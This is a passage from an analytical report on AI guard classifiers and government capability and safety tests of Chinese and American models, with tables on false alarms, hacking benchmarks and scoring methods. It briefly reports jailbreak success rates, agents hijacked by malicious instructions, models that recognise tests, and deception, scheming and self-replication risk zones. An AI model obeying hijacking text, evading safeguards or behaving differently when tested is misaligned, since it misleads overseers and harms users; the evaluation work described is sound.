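Western companies have built Qwen3Guard into software that other developers use. Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, publishes any-guardrail, a library that lets programmers call many guard classifiers in the same way. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard*, the library supports all three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen and uses the smallest by default.

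The library blocks "controversial" texts by default, so a developer who doesn't change the setting is using Qwen's strict mode, perhaps without knowing it. Texts that Qwen3Guard flags as politically sensitive also fail the check by default. The library reports which categories the classifier flagged, so a developer abroad could write a few lines of code to ignore the political one.

The same library supports Llama Guard, so a developer could replace that American classifier with the Chinese Qwen3Guard and keep most of the code. However, the library converts Qwen3Guard's labels of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" into risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, while Mozilla.ai notes that it returns no score for Llama Guard. The developer would have to reconsider any rule that depended on the score.

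Mozilla.ai also tested Qwen3Guard, which suggests more interest than listing it alone would. The classifier flagged 13% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark and 81% of those in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. Mozilla.ai probably used the default settings, and a looser mode might flag fewer harmless prompts.

The French company OVHcloud offers the classifier as a service. Its *Safety first detect harmful texts using an AI safeguard agent* lists the smallest and largest versions among the models its cloud customers can use. OVHcloud reports false alarm rates of 6% for the smallest version and 4% for the largest, and says attacks succeeded 20% of the time against both. Its 6% and Mozilla.ai's 81% can both be correct because the testers used different texts.

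Meta's licence restrictions in the European Union may make Qwen3Guard more attractive there. OVHcloud offers Qwen3Guard as a product, but that doesn't show how many customers pay for it or what they screen.

Other companies and projects make the classifiers easier to run without necessarily depending on them. *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, explains how to install Qwen3Guard on Nvidia or AMD chips. In the United States, Cloudflare hosts Llama Guard 3 for its customers and charges $0.484 per million input tokens. In China, Alibaba Cloud's commercial screening service uses Qwen3Guard, according to Qwen. This is the clearest record of the model in a working product, but Alibaba also made the model.

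### Llama Guard in Chinese hands

Llama Guard has reached several Chinese software platforms. By 2024, a user had copied Meta's Llama Guard folder to a code-sharing site hosted by Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. The folder contains documentation and a download script, and it directs readers to Meta's website to accept the licence and request the model itself. The copy is therefore evidence of little more than someone's interest in the software.

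PaddleNLP, Baidu's software library for language models, has a page titled *Llama-Guard-3-8B* that reproduces Meta's documentation but replaces the usual example code with a version for Baidu's own programming tools. A Chinese developer could paste this code into an existing Baidu-based system. But the page looks automatically converted, and Baidu may have added Llama Guard along with many other models, without any plan to use it.

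One Chinese user, ggg_0963, ran Llama Guard 3 on a Huawei Ascend chip and described the test in *Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证* on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site. The user downloaded the model from a copy on ModelScope with a single command, so apparently did not fill in Meta's form. Meta's records of its users' countries may omit many people in China for the same reason.

The user tested the model on general tasks rather than harmful content, asking for the capital of France, some computer code, a translation and the answer to 2 + 3 × 4. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the model scored 23.98% on the Huawei chip, compared with a baseline of 24.60% on a conventional graphics chip. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A badly broken model could also have scored about 24%, so the similar scores are weak evidence that Llama Guard works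 properly on Huawei hardware. A better check would give the same harmful and harmless texts to the model on both chips and compare the verdicts one by one.

None of these records describes a Chinese service that screens its users' messages with Llama Guard. Such a service may exist, but companies in China have little reason to build one because Llama Guard is weak in Chinese. The Qwen team's reuse of Meta's instruction template remains the best evidence of Meta's influence in China.

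### Polish classifiers and an Indian listing

Developers outside the US and China can use an American or Chinese classifier unchanged, borrow part of one, or build their own. Polish teams have both borrowed parts and built their own classifiers. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a small Polish model, uses Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories. Its developers trained it partly on Polish translations of the data behind WildGuard and PolyGuard, so it applies largely American definitions of harm to Polish text.

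Another Polish group, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), rejected this approach. In *Bielik Guard*, they explain that they started from Polish language models and defined only five categories: hate and aggression, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings on average. The team trained the classifier on the share of volunteers who put a text in each category. If 66% called a text hateful, for example, the model learned to score it about 0.66 for hate.

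The Bielik Guard team left out disinformation because judging it requires facts that change over time and context beyond the text. Bielik Guard therefore has no category like Llama Guard's "Elections" or Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics".

Wróbel and colleagues also ran the American and Chinese classifiers on 3,000 real prompts from Polish users. People then checked every flagged prompt against the rules of the classifier that had flagged it. A prompt that Qwen3Guard flagged counted as harmful only if it broke Qwen's own rules, so this comparison avoids much of the problem of scoring one policy by another. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

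| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1B) | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Bielik Guard (0.5B) | 89 | 67 | 22 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 537 | 42 | 495 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B) | 581 | 66 | 515 |

The small Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each correctly flagged 66 prompts, not necessarily the same ones, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms. A Polish company would have good reason to prefer the local model, which is also tied with HerBERT-PL-Guard as the smallest in the table.

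The comparison favours Bielik Guard in some ways. Its developers ran the test, and some of its training data also came from Polish users' prompts to chatbots. They tested only the smallest Qwen3Guard, and Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Polish. Nobody checked the prompts that all the classifiers labelled safe, so the table does not show how much harmful content each one missed. On a separate set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, the small Bielik Guard caught only 56%. An earlier version had caught 70%, before the team raised the threshold for flagging crime to reduce false alarms.

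Visitors to a public website can try Bielik Guard and rate its answers. Wróbel and colleagues describe this as deployment in production, but running a demonstration site is a much smaller commitment than using the tool to screen customers' messages at a bank or ministry.

Government use of guard classifiers is harder to find than government use of Inspect. India's government runs a portal for AI models and data, and Google's *ShieldGemma-2b* has been on it since September 2025. By May 2026 the page had 74 views and no downloads. Google's image classifier, listed as *ShieldGemma-2-4b-it*, had 102 views and four downloads. Indian developers can also get both models from Hugging Face, so these counts are a poor measure of how many of them use ShieldGemma. The listing also does not show that any Indian regulator uses it.

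## American and British government tests of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the best-documented case of a foreign government using Inspect. CAISI published four assessments between September 2025 and July 2026. In July 2026, AISI also published one, and the two bodies published another jointly.

| Published | Tester | Chinese models | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
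| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
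| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind on hacking |
| 23 July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, far behind the best American models |

In the first test, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The announcement of the results read partly as advertising. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

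The second test covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but the size of the improvement varied by benchmark. On the hacking benchmarks, both models solved 40.0% of Cybench, but K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On one set of mathematics problems, K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5.

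CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, using Inspect's built-in ReAct agent for multi-step tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the last row is CAISI's overall capability score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
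| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Capability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also names the ReAct agent. For one science benchmark from an American company, CAISI ran the implementation in the British AISI's public collection. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model four months older.

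UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. The two bodies used different tasks and limits, so their agreement is better evidence than a repeat of one test would have been. GLM-5.2 did worse in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

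UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* attributes the small number of tests to the way the model was hosted. In the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result applies at most to small and weakly defended companies. Neither this assessment nor AISI's own names the evaluation software, though AISI probably used Inspect for both.

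Moonshot says that K3 is comparable to the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) contrasts this claim with the governments' joint assessment. The claim and the assessment don't strictly conflict, because Moonshot was describing the model in general and the governments tested only hacking.

No later government assessment of a Chinese model appears to be public. On 24 November 2026, the only one NIST listed in the centre's news was of GLM-5.2. By then Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks is deliberately limited, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A low score on such tasks could mean either that the model cannot do them or that it only declines them, so a future tester would have to find out which.

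### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI's capability score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI doesn't know either number beforehand. It takes the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and finds the values that fit them best.

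Odds make the formula easier to use. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

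This ratio is larger than the benchmark results suggest. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, success rates of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only 5. This is probably mainly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of task, which V4 solves 1%, 50% and 99% of the time. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve about 12%, 93% and 99.9% of them. The averages would be 50% and 69%, an odds ratio of just over 2. Both models fail most of the hardest tasks and pass nearly all of the easiest, so the averages understate the difference between them.

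The formula also uses one number to describe a model's ability at everything, which suits V4 badly. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and trailed it by 17 points in abstract reasoning, yet its score of 800 implies that Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of success on any task. The score is an average over CAISI's suite, so it is a poor guide to how V4 will do on a particular job.

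CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding the American model with a similar score. For V4 that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

### The token budget

An agent can improve its score by working longer, so CAISI gives every model the same budget of "weighted tokens" for each task. Output counts in full, unique input at 23%, and total input at 2%. Total input is much larger than unique input because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every step.

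Suppose a model takes 100 steps and writes 200,000 tokens. It receives 300,000 tokens of unique input, but the repeated sending brings the total input to 15 million. The weighted count is

200,000 + 0.23 × 300,000 + 0.02 × 15,000,000 = 569,000

This run would fit within CAISI's budget of 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The budget for SWE-Bench Verified is 500,000, so CAISI would have stopped the run before the end. A model that reasons at length before each action uses up its budget in fewer steps, because output has the highest weight.

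AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for the simulated network. These limits look higher than the American ones, but AISI doesn't explain how it counts input that the scaffold resends. If it counts all resent input, the run in the example would use 15.2 million tokens, about six times the limit for a short task, so the same agent could run out of tokens under the British limit but not the American one.

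### The dispute over the eight-month gap

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own data put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap. According to its technical report, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, V4 falls "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and is "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate of the gap is therefore two to five months longer than DeepSeek's.

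Most of the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's results comes from the choice of benchmarks. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 or at most five points behind, roughly in line with DeepSeek's data. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). Within the nine benchmarks, those three provide all of the hacking and abstract reasoning results and half of the software engineering results, so they would carry half of the total weight.

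DeepSeek's choice of tests suited V4 better. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists the scores DeepSeek published, including 89.8 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where Opus 4.6 scored 75.3. But the company also published weaker results, such as 57.9 on a test of factual recall, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails leading proprietary models on tests of academic knowledge and reasoning.

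Two of the three benchmarks where V4 did poorly are not public, which lowers the risk of contamination (a model having seen the questions in training). V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on CAISI's private PortBench. The difference could be because V4 had seen some of the public problems, or because it is worse at the kind of work PortBench requires. Contamination can't easily explain the hacking result, because CTF-Archive-Diamond draws its challenges from a public platform and V4 still scored only 32%. Because PortBench is private, however, DeepSeek cannot rerun it to look for mistakes.

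Test settings account for a smaller part of the difference. DeepSeek reported 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It used the same settings for the American models, so they would widen the gap only if they hurt V4 more. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model answers questions without tools, both DeepSeek and CAISI got 90%. CAISI used this match to rule out errors in how it ran the model, but the match is not evidence that the ReAct agent suits V4 as well as it suits GPT-5.5.

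When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, second to GPT-5.5 among the five models in the report, but a drop of 5 points would have put it last. A tester who had not read Z.ai's instructions could have understated the model's performance without knowing it.

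CAISI's critics doubt its neutrality as well as its methods. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has its own political agenda. It compares CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. Part of this difference may come from the scales. A rise from 90% to 99% adds 9 points to an average of scores but multiplies the odds of success by 11, so gains near the top look larger on CAISI's scale.

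CAISI had anticipated the charge of selective testing and says it committed to its suite in advance, without choosing benchmarks by their results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it dropped tests on which V4 did well, and the table supports it by including the science and mathematics results. However, a suite fixed in advance can still favour one side if its designers choose subjects where that side is strong. CAISI also weakened its case with a chart that shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lags, though the eight-month estimate uses the full suite.

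Two months later, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 omitted the whole domain of abstract reasoning, including ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the widest margin. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six could be due to the missing test.

Some of CAISI's findings favour the Chinese companies, which is evidence against a crude bias. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. AISI also estimated that V4 was cheaper, at $1.19 for a full run of the simulated network attack, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

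Outside estimates of the gap fall on both sides of DeepSeek's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls DeepSeek's figure of three to six months broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead, while the newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further". For later models, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days. On hacking alone, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

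V4 was roughly eight months behind the best American models on CAISI's suite overall. The gap was smaller in mathematics and science, where V4 nearly matched them, and may have been larger in hacking and abstract reasoning.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot do not seem to have answered the government tests point by point. Their own announcements are the closest they have come to a response. Z.ai, for example, places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai cannot run.

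### Why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and then 24%

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Each flaw has up to 16 milestones, and the score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches. On 8 July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4%, with an error of 0.9. The joint assessment with AISI, published 15 days later, gives the same model's score on the benchmark as 24%, without explaining the difference.

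If all 16 milestones are available for every flaw, the difference is about 17 milestones out of 656. This could be due to chance, which would produce a gap this large about one time in 20 if 0.9 is the standard error and the second test was equally precise.

A change in the set-up is at least as likely. For the first test, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, adjusted the ReAct agent to resemble the benchmark's original scaffold, and allowed 300 messages per task. It also switched on AutoNudge, which presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops. UK AISI and CAISI do not describe the scaffold, message limit or number of runs behind the second figure. They updated their page on 12 August, so the 24% may include a correction.

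The difference of 2.6 points doesn't affect the ranking of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which scored 32%, but it matters more for comparisons across the two reports. The joint assessment describes K3 as "significantly below" the frontier, and *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the assessment did not name. Comparing K3 with Opus 4.8, which scored 38.1% in the first report, would put K3 only 6 points behind a leading American model. The highest score in the first report was 57.2%, so the unnamed models may have been newer, or the second set-up may have raised all the models' scores. Readers need the models' names and the settings to tell which, and a Chinese laboratory would need both to repeat the comparison.

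### Safeguards and security

The government tests also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether an attacker can take control of it. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

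GLM-5.2's results were more mixed. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of the tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models did. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took control of it.

In the 2026 tests, CAISI left the American companies' external filters on and added none to the Chinese models. This reflects what users get by default, since a company that downloads GLM-5.2 receives only the model. The comparison therefore measures the filters as well as the models' training, and a company could narrow the gap by adding a guard classifier such as Qwen3Guard. But because the weights are open, a malicious user can leave out the filter and remove the model's own refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of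 how easily people could misuse these models.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warns that the developers' online services may behave differently, especially in tests of security and safeguards. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a broader doubt in a report of 20 November, which found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If that is right, American officials can take only limited reassurance from a good result in a test like CAISI's.

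### Measuring Chinese Communist Party narratives

CAISI's 2025 assessment also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. CAISI tested the models with "politically sensitive questions", a phrase quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A fourfold difference can still mean low rates, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones.

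For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. A model that agreed with one out of ten talking points in every answer would score 10%, not 100%. K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with earlier ones because it had added questions and talking points since September. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not include this score.

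The reference answers came from the American side. CAISI says it built its private benchmarks, presumably including this one, with academic institutions and other federal agencies. People in that group decided what counts as a CCP talking point and which talking points are misleading. Many of these judgments are matters of fact. For example, the Chinese army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and a model that denies this is wrong. Other judgments, such as how to describe Taiwan's status, depend partly on wording. CAISI's two summaries do not separate the two kinds, so a reader can't tell how much of the score reflects false statements.

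CAISI calls the results "censorship", but its score measures agreement with talking points, so a model that refused to discuss Tiananmen at all would presumably score low. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring refusal. It tested how much 19 models' compliance rates fell when requests involved 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of the critical ones, and V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the models. This independent result supports CAISI's broader finding that DeepSeek's models treat Chinese politics differently from other subjects.

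Another way to avoid writing reference answers is to compare models with each other. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models and measured how far each model's answers deviated from the others'. DeepSeek R1 stood out, but the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts did not, so a finding about "R1" can depend on who hosts the model. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that a different group, such as Asian models, could have changed the result.

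## Chinese tests of American and Chinese models

Two months before CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek, Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested Chinese and American models side by side. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, of which nine are American, eight Chinese and one French. The laboratory used its own framework, OpenCompass, to test mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and the British government's Inspect software to test agents. It said Inspect suits agent tests because it supports outside tools, file access and tasks with many steps.

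### Green, yellow and red zones

The laboratory judged the results using a framework it had written with Concordia AI. Assessments under the framework take into account where a model operates, where a threat might come from and what the model can do. The framework defines a red line as an intolerable outcome and a yellow line as a scenario that could lead to one. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and suits routine use with continued monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

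No model crossed a red line in July 2025:

| Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research (a model secretly pursues its own aims during AI development) | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
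| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

These zones set out what a developer should do, whereas CAISI's assessments mostly rank models and estimate the gap between countries. But the lines describe outcomes and scenarios, so someone still has to judge whether a test score means a model has reached a line. An American tester with the same scores could reasonably put the model in a different zone.

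### What the laboratory ran in Inspect

The laboratory ran three benchmarks in Inspect. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require web research or work with files. USACO has 307 problems from an American programming olympiad. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. Shanghai AI Lab reports these results for eight of the models, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | GAIA | USACO | Cybench |
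|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 61.2 | 62.9 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 60.0 | 28.7 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 52.7 | 27.7 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 50.3 | 47.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 36.4 | 44.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 34.6 | 11.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 26.1 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 20.0 | 35.8 | 10.0 |

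DeepSeek R1-0528 came first in hacking, but only by one challenge out of 40. The laboratory ran each challenge once, so the 95% confidence interval for R1's 25% success rate runs from about 14% to 40%. The laboratory also tested Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and o4-mini rather than stronger American models on sale at the time, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models had caught up with American ones in hacking.

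For GAIA and USACO, the laboratory used Inspect's ReAct agent with a limit of 75 messages, which allows about 36 actions. It says in one passage that it scored both benchmarks by Pass@5 (success in any of five runs), but in another that it used Pass@5 only for GAIA and a single run for USACO. A foreign laboratory would not know whether to compare its own Pass@5 or single-run USACO results with the published ones.

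The Cybench settings are clearer. They allowed one run per challenge, up to three submitted answers and 30 messages, or about 14 actions. Inspect's own capture-the-flag example has the same message limit, so Shanghai AI Lab may have copied it from there. The lab attributes many of the failures at this limit to weak reasoning or a lack of knowledge. That may be right for the smallest models, but a stronger one may have needed more messages. CAISI later allowed 300 messages per task in one of its hacking tests.

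Extra submissions mattered much less than extra messages. Of the models' 90 correct solutions, 83 came on the first submission. With only one submission allowed, the average success rate would have fallen from 10.7% to 9.9%. At least in this test, results could be compared fairly safely between testers who allow one submission and those who allow three, but not between those who allow 30 messages and those who allow 300.

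Two other choices could have raised the scores. The agent had unrestricted internet access, so it may have found published solutions to Cybench's challenges, which come from past competitions. The laboratory also ran DeepSeek's models through a vendor's online service, whereas CAISI ran them on its own servers. On the other hand, the laboratory gave the models only a short description of each challenge, which it considered a more accurate test of risk than a version with hints.

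The green verdict on cyberattacks depends partly on these Cybench scores and partly on a second experiment the laboratory ran with more complete attacks. But with a higher message limit, some of the same models could have come closer to the yellow line.

### When failure counts as safety

Shanghai AI Laboratory converts each Cybench result into a "safety score" by subtracting the success rate from 1. DeepSeek R1 solved 25% of the challenges, so it scores 0.75, while a small Llama model that solved none scores 1. The score measures inability to hack and does not show whether a model would refuse to help a criminal.

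Shanghai AI Lab compares these safety scores with a general capability score and finds that more capable models are less safe. It interprets this as a trade-off between capability and safety. Its definition of safety makes much of this finding unavoidable, because solving hacking competition exercises lowers the safety score, and models that are better at programming and reasoning usually solve more of them. A capable model trained to refuse criminal requests would still get a low safety score if it completed these exercises.

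The capability score is also hard to carry from one report to another. The laboratory rescales each benchmark so that the worst model in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On GAIA, the scores ranged from 4.9 to 61.2, so R1's 50.3 becomes (50.3 − 4.9)/(61.2 − 4.9), or 0.81. If the laboratory added a model that scored 90, R1's score would drop to 0.53, even though its answers had not changed. The final score gives equal weight to general benchmarks and to benchmarks on the specific subject, such as cybersecurity knowledge. To reproduce the final score, another tester would need the same group of models as well as the same tasks.

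Fattahi (2026), in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to tell tests from real use. A good safety score from any country may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

### Version 1.5 and the disappearance of Inspect

The laboratory updated its report in February 2026. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It no longer cites Inspect or OpenCompass. It summarises the old Cybench experiment but does not repeat it on the new models. Its table of risks has no zone verdicts, so a reader can't easily see whether any model has moved from green to yellow.

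The new hacking tests use the PACEbench benchmark and a different agent, CAI, which specialises in penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). The laboratory's main hacking results therefore no longer come from the same scaffold as CAISI's, though it may still use Inspect for other work.

PACEbench has 32 environments in four groups. In 17 of them, the model attacks one machine with one known flaw. In seven, it faces several machines and may have to find the vulnerable ones. In five, it must break into one machine to reach the next. In the last three, a firewall protects the target. The model gets up to five independent runs per task, with a limit of 80 steps in the first group and 150 in the others. The overall score weights the four groups at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

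Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall. Their table, however, credits Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 with one success each out of three, and their overall scores include it. Each success is worth 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.067. The last column below takes it out:

| Model | Published score | Score if the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 0.268 |
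| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 | 0.086 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Claude stays first either way, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max shrinks from 0.090 to 0.023. The text also calls Seed-OSS the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 rank below it in the table.

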